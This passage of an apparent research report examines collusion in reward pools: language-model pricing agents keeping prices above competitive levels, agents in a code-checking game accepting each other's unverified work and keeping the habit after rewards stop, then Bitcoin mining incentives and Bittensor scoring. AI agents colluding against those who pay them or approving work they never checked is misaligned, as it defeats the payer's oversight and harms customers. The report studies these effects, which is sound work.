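The last prompt spells out a full plan for joint restraint, backed by a reward-punishment scheme, so the agents did not arrive at low bids on their own. The experiment shows that two agents can carry out a collusive plan without exchanging messages if each has received the plan separately. That should still worry a payer, because the plan fits in a paragraph and any contributor can write it. The second prompt is the fairer test of whether agents discover restraint unaided, and its results were weak.

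Yao and colleagues tested retaliation in a different game, in which two firms choose quantities and each earns 15 minus their combined output on every unit it sells. The competitive outcome is 5 units each, and joint profit is highest at 3.75 each. The agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. The experimenters then raised one firm's output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and the agent running the other firm raised its own output to 5. When the experimenters cut the first firm's output to 2.5 in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75.

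The agents showed less restraint near the end of the game. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent produced 5.25, the best reply to 4.5. Standard theory predicts no restraint in any round if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so the players compete in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. These agents still cooperated for most of the game, as people often do.

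Yao and colleagues attribute the cooperation to a sense of fairness. They model each agent as if it gave its rival's profit a weight θ, similar to the social weight that Bandiera and colleagues estimated for fruit pickers. If an agent produces 4 units and its rival produces 5, another unit would add 15 − 8 − 5 = 2 to the agent's own profit and reduce its rival's by 5, so an agent that stops there acts as if θ were 0.4. By the time both agents produced 3.75 units, θ had risen to 1.

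As with the pickers, this weight describes behaviour without establishing a motive. An agent that cared only about its own profit would make the same moves if it expected the rival to follow. In the reasoning Yao and colleagues quote, the low bidder mostly discusses its own earnings, and θ fell to zero in the last round, when restraint could no longer bring any return.

Two conditions stopped the agents from cooperating. In games with more than two agents, they held back only if each could see what every other agent had done. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not approach the best joint outcome, even though an agent can calculate its own best reply from the total alone. They also didn't know how many rivals they had, so they could not estimate the group's profit. The fruit pickers, too, held back only where they could see one another.

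The other condition was a large difference between the agents. When one valued output only slightly more than its rival did, both still behaved as if they were equal. Once the gap passed a certain size, they switched abruptly to selfish best replies. Contributors to a real pool often have very different costs, which would make this kind of restraint harder to reach.

Yao and colleagues call the low-bid outcome the social optimum because it maximises the bidders' combined profit. That total excludes the operator, who receives the bids. When both bids fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the bidders together gain 0.8 and the operator loses the same amount. In a pool that pays for real work, agents that do less work save real costs, but the payer loses that work. The agents and the payer together are better off only if the work was worth less than it cost.

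### Sellers that all run on the same model

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports a better test of whether agents hold back from competing without being told to. The researchers put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, and could write notes to itself for the next round. The researchers prompted the agents to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

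They tried two versions of this prompt, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. The cautious version added an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability. The competitive version added a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 with both. The cautious prompt brought profits close to those of a cartel. With the competitive prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway to the cartel price of 1.93, and the profit gain was about 55%. The agents reached these prices within 300 rounds, far fewer than the Q-learning programs needed to settle.

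The reminder altered the price through a small change of emphasis and gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the cautious prompt whether undercutting a competitor sells more, the agents consistently answered yes.

Later models show a similar pattern at lower prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the cautious prompt with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 43%. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The cautious prompt again led to higher prices, above the competitive level in 76% of runs, while the average price with the competitive prompt fell below that level. The effect of the wording seems more consistent across models than the amount of collusion.

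Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether the idea affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars and had it set the price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a cartel's markup. Replacing the notes with a plan to undercut the rival lowered prices by almost as much. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone could hardly explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

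The agents punished price cuts only mildly. When one agent's price was 1.00 lower in one round, its rival's price in the next was about 0.10 lower with the cautious prompt and 0.02 lower with the competitive prompt, other things equal. These figures are correlations from ordinary play. Fish and colleagues did not report the most profitable strategy against each agent, so it is unclear whether such small responses would deter a determined rival. The Q-learning programs later failed that test.

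When an agent using the cautious prompt was paired with one using the competitive prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The cautious agent charged more than its rival and earned less.

### Markets with different models

Competing firms may well use models from different companies. Lee tested this in September 2026 with four sellers, using cheap models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each had its step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The agents received a shortened version of the cautious prompt and saw the last 20 rounds. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. In this market the competitive price is 1.33 and the cartel price is 2.05.

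| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
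| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The four GPT sellers had the lowest profits and the highest prices. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted well above the cartel level and drove customers away. The same mistake would not reduce the agents' combined pay in a reward pool, where the total payment is fixed.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the market with one seller of each kind was much more competitive than the average single-model market, and half of its runs ended near the competitive outcome. None of the other mixtures' effects remained statistically significant once Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

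The sellers' opening prices had a lasting effect. Gemini sellers always started at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50, both far above the cartel price. Prices fell over the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped moving. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. High prices therefore lasted with little retaliation, much as they did among the Q-learning programs that had stopped experimenting.

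Sellers that kept prices up could gain less than rivals that slightly undercut them. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87%, against 59% for Gemini. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Economists have long predicted this result for price leaders, because their rivals sell more by charging slightly less.

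The same thing happens in a pool. Suppose two contributors share 100, each unit costs 1, and one gives 5 units while the other gives 6. The first earns 40.5 and the second 48.5, but both do better than the 25 each would earn by competing. The Gemini bidder that went down to 0.1 likewise earned half its rival's profit, but more than it had at the start. A contributor can lead others to hold back and still gain if it tolerates their giving slightly more than it does.

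Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that larger groups of sellers had more difficulty colluding. They used DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Two agents with long horizons raised prices 22% above the competitive level, three raised them by 36%, four by 11% and five by only 3%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the competitive price changes with the number of sellers. However, collusion also took longer to develop and was less stable in the larger groups.

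When Keppo and colleagues set a language-model agent against a Q-learning program, prices stayed within 8% of the competitive level. Pairing a larger version of the language model with a smaller one did not protect customers, because the smaller version followed the larger one's lead and the final price barely changed.

### Checking each other's code

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests whether collusion continues once its cause is gone. The experiment used a game devised by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents each decide whether a piece of Python code contains a bug, exchange messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent is allowed to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, which records every tool the partner used. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each message can hold only 200, so an agent can follow the rule only by rejecting.

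The scoring encouraged the agents to break this rule. An agent earned 10 points if its verdict matched whether its partner had actually done the task correctly, and another 10 if the partner's verdict on the agent's work was right. Accepting usually earned more points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted, and treated collusion as established once this had happened twice.

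Cahyono saved 15 pairs at that point for each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Collusion took an average of 6.0, 3.1 and 6.7 episodes respectively to become established in these pairs. Cahyono then resumed each saved history several times, changing one thing each time. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion was established | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
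|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, rewards continue | 12% | 79% | 16% |
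| Both memories erased, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards never colluded. The reward was therefore needed to start the behaviour but not to continue it.

When one agent was replaced after the rewards stopped, joint acceptance ended only because the newcomer followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. When the rewards continued, newcomers learned to accept unverified work too. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one newcomer were colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs always colluded in both cases. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was another company's model.

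Q-learning programs mostly stopped colluding when they were paired with an unfamiliar partner. The language-model agents, however, seem to have learned a more general rule that a summary is good enough evidence, which they could apply with any partner.

Whether this counts as collusion is debatable. An agent in this game usually earns more by accepting whatever its partner does, so it has no incentive to defect and needs no threat to deter it. A contributor that joins others in holding back, by contrast, gives up an immediate gain. Cahyono considers it reasonable for agents to adapt to a rule nobody could follow, and thinks the problem is what they did after the reward was gone.

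Further tests support a fairly mild interpretation of this behavior. When an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the full log, none of them lied to protect a partner, although the partner would lose 10 points if they told the truth. They rarely accepted work that the partner had admitted might be wrong. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding could read the whole log, and they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. This game provides little evidence about whether contributors would jointly hold back work, but good evidence that habits formed under a bad incentive can persist after the payer has corrected it.

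### Instructions, memory and visibility

Instructions strongly affected the agents in all of these experiments, but not always as intended. Telling agents to consider only the current round produced competitive bids in Yao and colleagues' game and competitive prices in Keppo and colleagues' game. Fish and colleagues gave agents a milder instruction, that earlier profit was preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, from 1.69 to 1.68, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes, although the usual theory is that such impatience should have weakened collusion.

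Forbidding collusion in the prompt does not reliably prevent it either. Garra found that a written warning reduced above-competitive pricing without ending it. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), which tested sellers that choose quantities, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion but an enforced rule did. Asking the model beforehand whether it would help sellers collude is no safeguard, because GPT-4, the model behind Fish and colleagues' main results, assured a user that it would not.

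Memory can sustain collusion, but the effect of erasing it depends on how an agent behaves when it starts afresh. New agents in the code-checking game followed the rule, so erasing both agents' memories stopped the collusion. Erasing only part of the record often failed to stop it. When the earlier chat was erased, joint acceptance fell to zero for GPT-6-Luna and to 45% for Gemini, but stayed at 100% for DeepSeek.

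Cahyono also ran a small pilot in Fish and colleagues' market. New GPT-6-Luna sellers started near the highest permitted price, above what a cartel would charge, so replacing colluding sellers with new ones raised prices. A payer who plans to reset contributors' agents should first find out how much work those agents do in their first rounds after a reset.

Prices also depended on what the agents could see of one another. Keppo and colleagues gave one of two sellers less information about its rival's past prices, and the increase over the competitive price fell from 22% to 7%. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of running an agent in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that read the full record of prices and chose a new price each round kept prices high against copies of themselves.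 Agents that read only a summary of their own profits, and periodically updated a set of probabilities for different prices, moved towards the competitive level. The two setups differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference in prices came from hiding the rival's prices.

Visibility had the opposite effect in the code-checking game, where careless approvals stopped with complete logs. A reviewer can reject bad work more easily after reading the underlying work, but letting contributors follow one another's output makes it easier for them to hold back together. A payer would therefore want to distinguish between publishing scores and showing checkers the evidence behind them.

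These experiments also left out much of what a real pool would involve. Most of the agents could not talk to each other outside the game. Fish and colleagues mention an Andon Labs simulation in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude, so experiments without such communication may understate the risk of collusion. But the markets had at most five sellers, and Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that collusion weakens quickly as the number of agents grows.

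The evidence is limited in other ways too. The low bids in Kelly's mechanism come from three trials, and the main experiments by Fish and colleagues, Lee, and Cahyono had only 15 to 21 runs per condition. Cahyono repeated the test of telling GPT-6-Luna agents that rewards had stopped, using database searches instead of code, and joint acceptance dropped to 1 episode in 25. Lee expects the ranking of models to go out of date within months. Every agent played for points or simulated profits, so no agent had an owner who would rewrite its prompt after losing money.

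## Bitcoin's mining reward

Bitcoin pays miners, the owners of the computers that maintain it, a total of about 450 new coins a day however much computing power they supply. Those coins were worth about $27 million in late November 2026, so miners could save a lot of money by jointly supplying less power. There is little evidence that they do, although a large miner could sometimes profit from supplying less on its own.

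### From block reward to shared pool

Miners record transactions in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner has to solve a puzzle that can only be solved by guessing, and the first to solve it receives the whole reward, currently 3.125 bitcoins plus a small amount in fees. Every guess has the same chance, so a miner that makes 1% of the guesses wins 1% of the rewards on average. Mining is therefore a proportional-share pool run as a lottery, where a miner's score is the number of guesses it makes. This score is unusually hard to inflate because anyone can check a solution instantly.

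The network's users pay the mining reward, and they want an attack to be expensive. Anyone who controlled more than half of the computing power could rewrite recent transactions.

Block rewards form a fixed pool only because Bitcoin's software resets the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks, so that a block takes ten minutes on average. Otherwise, twice as many guesses would find twice as many blocks. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that the 2,016 blocks up to 27 November took 13 days instead of 14, so the difficulty rose by 7.61% and each unit of computing power then earned 7.08% less.

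Miners measure power in petahashes per second. One petahash is a million billion guesses. The network was running at about 1,038,600 petahashes per second and issuing 450 new coins a day, so one petahash per second earned 450/1,038,600, or 0.000433 coins a day.

### If every miner halved its power

A miner with 1% of the computing power earns 4.5 coins a day. Suppose all miners switch off half their machines. Blocks now take 20 minutes, so the miner earns 2.25 coins a day, and the next reset is up to four weeks away. After the reset, the puzzle is half as hard, and the miner earns 4.5 coins a day again with half its original electricity bill.

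*Factors determining maximum energy consumption of Bitcoin miners* (2021) also argues that miners would gain by jointly keeping their power as low as possible, and adds that open entry instead pushes their power up.

A miner that broke such an arrangement would double its income at once, while the others would lose nothing until the next reset. Even with this delay, about 500 equal miners could in principle hold their power near zero under the n/(n + 1) threshold, given rounds of two weeks and a discount rate of 5% a year. A bigger obstacle to collusion is that miners can tell from early blocks that somebody has added power, but not who.

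The cartel also can't keep outsiders away. *Targeted Nakamoto* (2024) derives that total computing power under free entry depends on the value of the reward and the cost of mining, but not on the difficulty of the puzzle. If a cartel of all existing miners halved its power, pay per guess would double and newcomers would join until pay fell back to the cost of a guess, leaving the members with half their old share.

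China's 2021 ban on mining gives a rough idea of how long newcomers might take to respond to a voluntary cartel. The ban forced many miners to switch off, which raised pay per guess for everyone else. The difficulty returned to its earlier peak after 253 days, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). Some of the returning machines were existing ones that had moved abroad, so newcomers might take more or less time.

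*Mind the Mining* (Goren and Spiegelman, 2019) showed that a large miner can profit, without any agreement with other miners, by switching off in every other period between resets. Suppose a miner has 20 of the network's 100 units of computing power, each period pays 100 in total, and competition has reduced everyone's profit to zero. A tenth of the miner's costs are fixed and the rest is electricity.

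| | Everyone mines | Large miner idle | Large miner returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Large miner's income | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Large miner's costs | 20 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Large miner's profit | 0 | −2.5 | 4 |
| Other miners' profit | 0 | 0 | 16 |

While the large miner is idle, the others take longer to find the 2,016 blocks, so the next puzzle is easier. The miner then returns and collects its usual 20 in less time, using less electricity. Over both periods it gains 1.5, or about 0.73 per normal period. With the best permanent cut, to about 14.3 units of power, it would gain only 0.29.

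The strategy is profitable whenever a(1 − a) is larger than the fixed part of the miner's costs, where a is the miner's share of total power. With fixed costs at 10%, a share of 12% is enough. The other miners gain even more per unit of power, so they have no reason to retaliate.

The idle periods hurt users because an attacker then needs less power to outweigh everyone else. Goren and Spiegelman found that newcomers can make this worse by joining only for the profitable periods. This raises the difficulty of the periods in between, which may drive more miners to switch off then. Free entry therefore protects the payer less well when the total payment adjusts with a delay.

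Recent pay shows no sign that miners have successfully colluded to limit their computing power, since a working cartel would have switched off machines long before pay fell to its recent level. On 6 December 2026, one petahash per second earned a record low of $19.04 a day (Belov, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*). At an electricity price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, a fairly new machine, the Antminer S21 XP, earned $5.14 a day and used $4.37 of electricity. An older model, the S19K Pro, lost about a dollar a day.

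### Computing power and the value of the reward

Over a few weeks, computing power hardly responds to the value of the reward, although with free entry it should rise and fall in proportion. The table combines price and computing power figures from BTC Mining Markets with the October difficulty that EconoTimes reported.

| Period ending | Average power, thousand petahashes per second | Price of a coin at the end | Daily reward | Daily pay per petahash per second after the reset |
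|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2026 | 1,062 | $81,287 | $36.6 million | $34.4 |
| 14 November 2026 | 965 | $64,115 | $28.9 million | $29.9 |
| 27 November 2026 | 1,039 | $59,864 | $26.9 million | $25.9 |

The reward lost 26% of its value in four weeks, but mining power ended only 2% lower. Mining power rose in the second half of November while the price was still falling. Luck in finding blocks usually moves these figures by about 2%, so it can't explain the swings of 7% to 9%.

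Computing power probably responds slowly to the price because miners have already paid for their machines and keep them running as long as they earn enough to cover their electricity. The response is easier to see over a year. *Bitcoin Price Today* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported in late November that computing power had fallen below its level of a year earlier. The price was not the only influence, since some miners were also moving resources to AI data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026).

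When pay falls, the least efficient miners drop out first. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) proves that a miner stays active only if its cost per unit of computing power is below the reward divided by total computing power, the same cutoff that Cornes and Hartley found for pools in general. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the S19K Pro uses $27.60 of electricity a day for each petahash per second, and the newer S21 XP uses $16.20. At that price, the S19K Pro earned enough to cover its electricity in mid-November but not at the end of the month. By 6 December it needed electricity at 3.5 cents or less to break even, while the S21 XP could break even at up to 5.9 cents.

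Modest cost differences can concentrate mining power a lot. If three miners have a unit cost of 1 and a fourth has a unit cost of 0.8, the fourth gets 37% of the mining power and the others get 21% each.

Better machines also change how much spending a given score represents. In *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining* (2020), spending on energy stays constant in equilibrium when the price is constant, and all growth in computing power comes from better technology. A payer who wanted guesses for their own sake would benefit from this growth. Bitcoin's users probably don't, because they are protected by how much an attacker would have to spend, and an attacker can buy the same machines.

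### Moving between Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash

Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin in 2017 and kept the same puzzle, so miners can switch between the two with the same machines. Both coins also follow the same reward schedule. If a Bitcoin Cash coin is worth 1% as much as a Bitcoin, its miners should supply about 1% as much computing power. If 1% of Bitcoin's miners then switch to Bitcoin Cash, they double the computing power there and, once the difficulty adjusts, halve the pay per unit of power. The miners left on Bitcoin gain only about 1%, so nearly all of the instability falls on the coin with the smaller total reward.

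*Using Economic Risk to Model Miner Hash Rate Allocation in Cryptocurrencies* (2018) reports that miners' choices between coins are related to short-term profitability. *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* (2019) studies "fickle" miners, who switch when the difficulty changes because it is easier to predict than the price. Bitcoin Cash often lacked loyal miners early on. Data on individual miners are less clear, and *Measuring Miner Decentralization in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2022) names only one potential example, the mining group BTC.TOP.

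*Incentive Attacks in BTC* (Doger and Ulukus, 2025) describes such switching as frequent and shows that it also helps miners who stay on Bitcoin. A miner that leaves for one period makes the next puzzle easier, as an idle miner does, but earns money elsewhere in the meantime. Per unit of power, income from Bitcoin rises as much for the miners who stay as for the switcher. Miners who stay on Bitcoin Cash can still lose, even though its developers have made its difficulty adjust faster.

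### Which sharing rules resist splitting and merging

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked whether Bitcoin could divide its reward by a better rule than proportional sharing. They define a rule as any formula that turns a list of miners' computing power into a list of expected payments, none of them negative, and they require four properties:

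- **Symmetry:** a payment depends on miners' power and not on their names.
- **Budget balance:** the payments add up to the whole reward. A weaker version lets the rule hold some of it back.
- **Sybil-proofness:** no miner gains by splitting its power among several identities.
- **Collusion-proofness:** no group gains by merging into one identity and sharing the proceeds in proportion to power.

If miners care only about average earnings, proportional sharing is the only rule with all four properties. To prove this, suppose every miner splits into identities of one unit each. By symmetry and budget balance, each of the m units then receives 1/m of the reward. If a miner with h units received more than h/m before splitting, h separate one-unit miners could gain by merging. If it received less than h/m, it would gain by splitting. The properties rule out both gains, so the miner must receive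 exactly h/m.

Two other rules show what goes wrong. Suppose one miner has 2 units of power and two miners have 1 unit each.

| Reward divided in proportion to | Large miner receives | Large miner if it splits in two | Small miners together | Small miners if they merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Square of power | 67% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Square root of power | 41% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

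Squares make merging profitable and square roots make splitting profitable.

More rules become possible if the payer can hold back part of the reward. Under what Chen and colleagues call generalised proportional rules, the payer divides a fraction c of the reward in proportion to power, where c depends on total power and never falls as total power rises. For example, a rule could pay half the reward when total power is below 100 units and all of it above that, which would also give the payer some way to discourage miners from jointly holding back power. Generalised proportional rules are the only ones that satisfy weak budget balance, symmetry, sybil-proofness and a slightly stricter form of collusion-proofness, which also forbids mergers that help some members and harm none.

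*HaPPY-Mine* (2021) proposes a reward that shrinks as total mining power grows. This limits crowding, but it falls outside the family of reward pools this report covers, because a miner alone on the network could collect more by switching machines off.

"Collusion-proof" here means only that miners can't gain by merging their identities. It doesn't rule out miners jointly holding back power. The axioms take each miner's power as given and leave out the cost of supplying it, so proportional sharing still satisfies all four properties when every miner halves its power.

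### Why miners join pools

In practice most miners do merge. A single S21 XP working alone would win a block about once every 73 years at the network's November level of computing power. Its owner can instead earn a small, steady income by joining a mining pool, a group that combines its computing power and shares the rewards. Members send the pool's manager partial solutions, which come from the same guessing but are much easier to find. The manager counts each member's partial solutions to estimate how much power that member supplied.

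The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover this motive, because it assumes that miners don't mind risk. Suppose instead that a miner values a reward at its square root, so that 100 is worth 10 and 50 is worth 7.07. Two miners who each have a 10% chance of winning 100 have an expected value of 1 each. If they merge, each has a 20% chance of receiving 50, which raises the expected value to 1.41.

Chen and colleagues proved that no rule can remove this temptation if it gives the whole reward to one winner and all miners dislike risk in the same way. Any such rule that is symmetric, never overspends and doesn't reward splitting makes some merger profitable, unless it pays nothing. If two halves of a miner had a better combined chance of winning than the whole miner, splitting would be profitable. Merging the halves therefore doesn't lower their combined chance of winning, and it makes each prize smaller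 but more frequent.

Contributors have no reason to merge for insurance if the payer gives each of them its exact share with certainty, instead of holding a lottery. Bitcoin could come close to this by counting partial solutions itself, as pool managers do.

### Splitting decisions and splitting stakes

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) studies pro-rata games, in which players split a payment in proportion to their contributions, and the size of the payment can depend on the total contributed. These games are sybil-proof, but many stop being so if a player can commit to having several identities that each pursue their own profit, for instance by delegating to separate programs.

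In the pool of 100 with four owners, running a second program raises one owner's profit from 6.25 to 8. A third raises it to 8.33, and a fourth lowers it to 8.16. The best number of programs for an owner always equals the number of rival programs. If all four owners run three programs each, there are 12 competitors, and each owner's profit falls to 2.08. The payer benefits, receiving 91.7 units instead of 75. Each owner would then want still more programs, until the cost of creating them stopped the escalation.

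The same authors calculated how much of a reward can be split equally among accounts that are free to create. To make extra accounts unprofitable, the payer has to cut the total payment to n/2^(n − 1) of the reward when n accounts appear, which is half the reward for four accounts and about 2% for ten. Paying by contribution avoids this reduction if the payer can measure contributions.

Splitting can also be profitable when there are several pools, even if one owner controls everything. In *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games*, Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2025) studied networks that select participants by the coins they deposit, called their stake, instead of by computing power. In their model, a pool earns a reward of 1 if its total stake reaches a threshold, and divides the reward among its members in proportion to their stake.

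Suppose the threshold is 32 coins. Two members with 17 coins each form one pool, and a third member with 17 coins forms another with 15 small members who have one coin each. Each member of the first pool receives half a reward. If one of them moves a single coin to the second pool, it receives 16/33 of a reward from the first and 1/33 from the second, a total of 0.515. The move helps because the first pool held more coins than the second, and withdrawing one increases the share that each of the member's remaining coins earns there. Moving all 17 coins would earn the member only 17/49, or 0.35.

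Kiayias and colleagues compared this rule with the Shapley value, which pays members according to how often their arrival would lift the pool over the threshold if everyone joined in random order. They found equilibria under the Shapley rule in which no large member gains by splitting. Other arrangements of members were still vulnerable to splitting, and the researchers don't expect any useful rule to prevent it in every arrangement.

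### Searching for profitable deviations

Some miners might increase their share by breaking the rules. In selfish mining, a miner keeps a new block secret and starts on the next one, while the others waste effort on a block that the secret one may later replace. According to Doger and Ulukus, Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed that this can be profitable for anyone with at least a third of the mining power, even if the miner's blocks never reach others first. The miner loses money until the mining difficulty falls, which takes at least several weeks. This may be why observers have rarely, if ever, seen selfish mining.

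Mining pools are easier to cheat. A member can submit partial solutions, which count towards its pay, and throw away the full solutions that earn the pool its reward. This is score inflation, since partial solutions are only a measure of useful work. The Eligius pool reported losing 300 bitcoins this way in 2014. Doger and Ulukus found that honest miners outside the pool usually gain more from such an attack than the attacker does. They also found that an attacker who adjusts its power during the attack can profit immediately, especially against small pools.

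Researchers first calculated the best attacks with exact methods, which become impractical once a model includes several attackers or changing transaction fees. *SquirRL* (2019) instead used deep reinforcement learning, which approximately reproduced known attacks and could handle several competing attackers. Later studies applied similar methods to transaction fees.

SquirRL cannot prove that a reward rule is secure, because the program may fail to find an attack that exists. The result also depends on what the program maximises. A search that measured only a miner's share of the rewards would miss Goren and Spiegelman's strategy, which lowers that share but profits by saving electricity.

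## Bittensor, where interested parties set the scores

Bittensor, which Jacob Steeves founded in 2019 according to Fortune (2025), pays people to run AI models. Other participants score the models, because no program can tell whether an AI model's answer is useful as easily as Bitcoin's software can check a miner's solution. The scorers earn money from the same pool, and some may own the models they score.

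### Who receives the new tokens

Bittensor issues 0.5 TAO, its currency, every 12 seconds. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) valued this at about $1.2 million a day in March 2026, spread over 128 sub-networks, or subnets. Each subnet is a market for one service, such as translation or data storage, and has its own token. The new TAO goes mainly into a reserve where people can trade it for the subnet's token. The subnet pays its participants a fixed number of its own tokens per round. People who already hold tokens bear the cost, because each new token dilutes their holdings.

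*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, July 2025) reported that 41% of a subnet's payment goes to the people who run the models, 41% to those who score them and 18% to the subnet's owner. The split had not changed by August 2026, according to Bittensor's own guide, *Emission*. The network calls the first two groups miners and validators, but this report calls them workers and scorers to avoid confusion with Bitcoin's miners.

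A scorer's influence depends on its stake, meaning the tokens it has deposited or that other holders have delegated to it. Those holders receive part of its earnings.

### From scores to pay

Suppose that a subnet has three scorers: A with 40% of the stake, B with 35% and C with 25%. There are two workers, P and Q. P does 80% of the useful work and Q does 20%, so A and B score them 0.8 and 0.2. But C secretly owns Q and gives it a score of 1, leaving 0 for P. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the specification of the scoring algorithm, turns these scores into pay in four steps:

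1. **Find the consensus.** For each worker, the algorithm takes the highest score that scorers with at least half of the stake support. This is the stake-weighted median. It is 0.8 for P, and 0.2 for Q because only C gave Q more.
2. **Clip the scores.** The algorithm cuts any score above the consensus down to it, so C's score for Q falls from 1 to 0.2. It does not raise low scores, so P still has a 0 from C.
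3. **Pay the workers.** The algorithm multiplies each clipped score by the scorer's stake and adds up the results. P gets 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 and Q gets 0.2, so P receives 75% of the workers' money and Q 25%.
4. **Pay the scorers.** Each scorer earns a share of the scorers' money that depends on its stake and on how much of its scoring survived the clipping.

The last step involves "bonds" between scorers and workers, which the network averages over time. If scores stay the same from round to round and the network applies its default penalty, the formulas reduce to

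scorer's pay ∝ stake × sum of its clipped scores

A and B each keep their full total of 1, while C keeps 0.2. C therefore holds 25% of the stake but earns 0.25 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or about 6%, of the scorers' money.

| Share of pay | All score honestly | C favours Q | B and C favour Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker P | 80% | 75% | 0% |
| Worker Q | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Scorer A | 40% | 50% | 12% |
| Scorer B | 35% | 44% | 51% |
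| Scorer C | 25% | 6% | 37% |

When C acts alone, its worker gains 5 percentage points and C loses about 19. The two groups share equal amounts of money, so the favouritism costs C more than it brings in. Without clipping, Q would have received 40%.

According to Bittensor's *Emissions* page, the network also removes any score that a participant gives itself, unless that participant owns the subnet. This would not stop C, because C and Q have separate identities.

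### When most of the stake colludes

If B joins C, the two hold 60% of the stake and their false scores become the consensus. The algorithm then clips A's honest score for P to zero and treats A as the dishonest party. B's own pay rises from 35% to 51%, even if C gives it none of Q's earnings. A can recover its 40% only by also scoring Q at 1.

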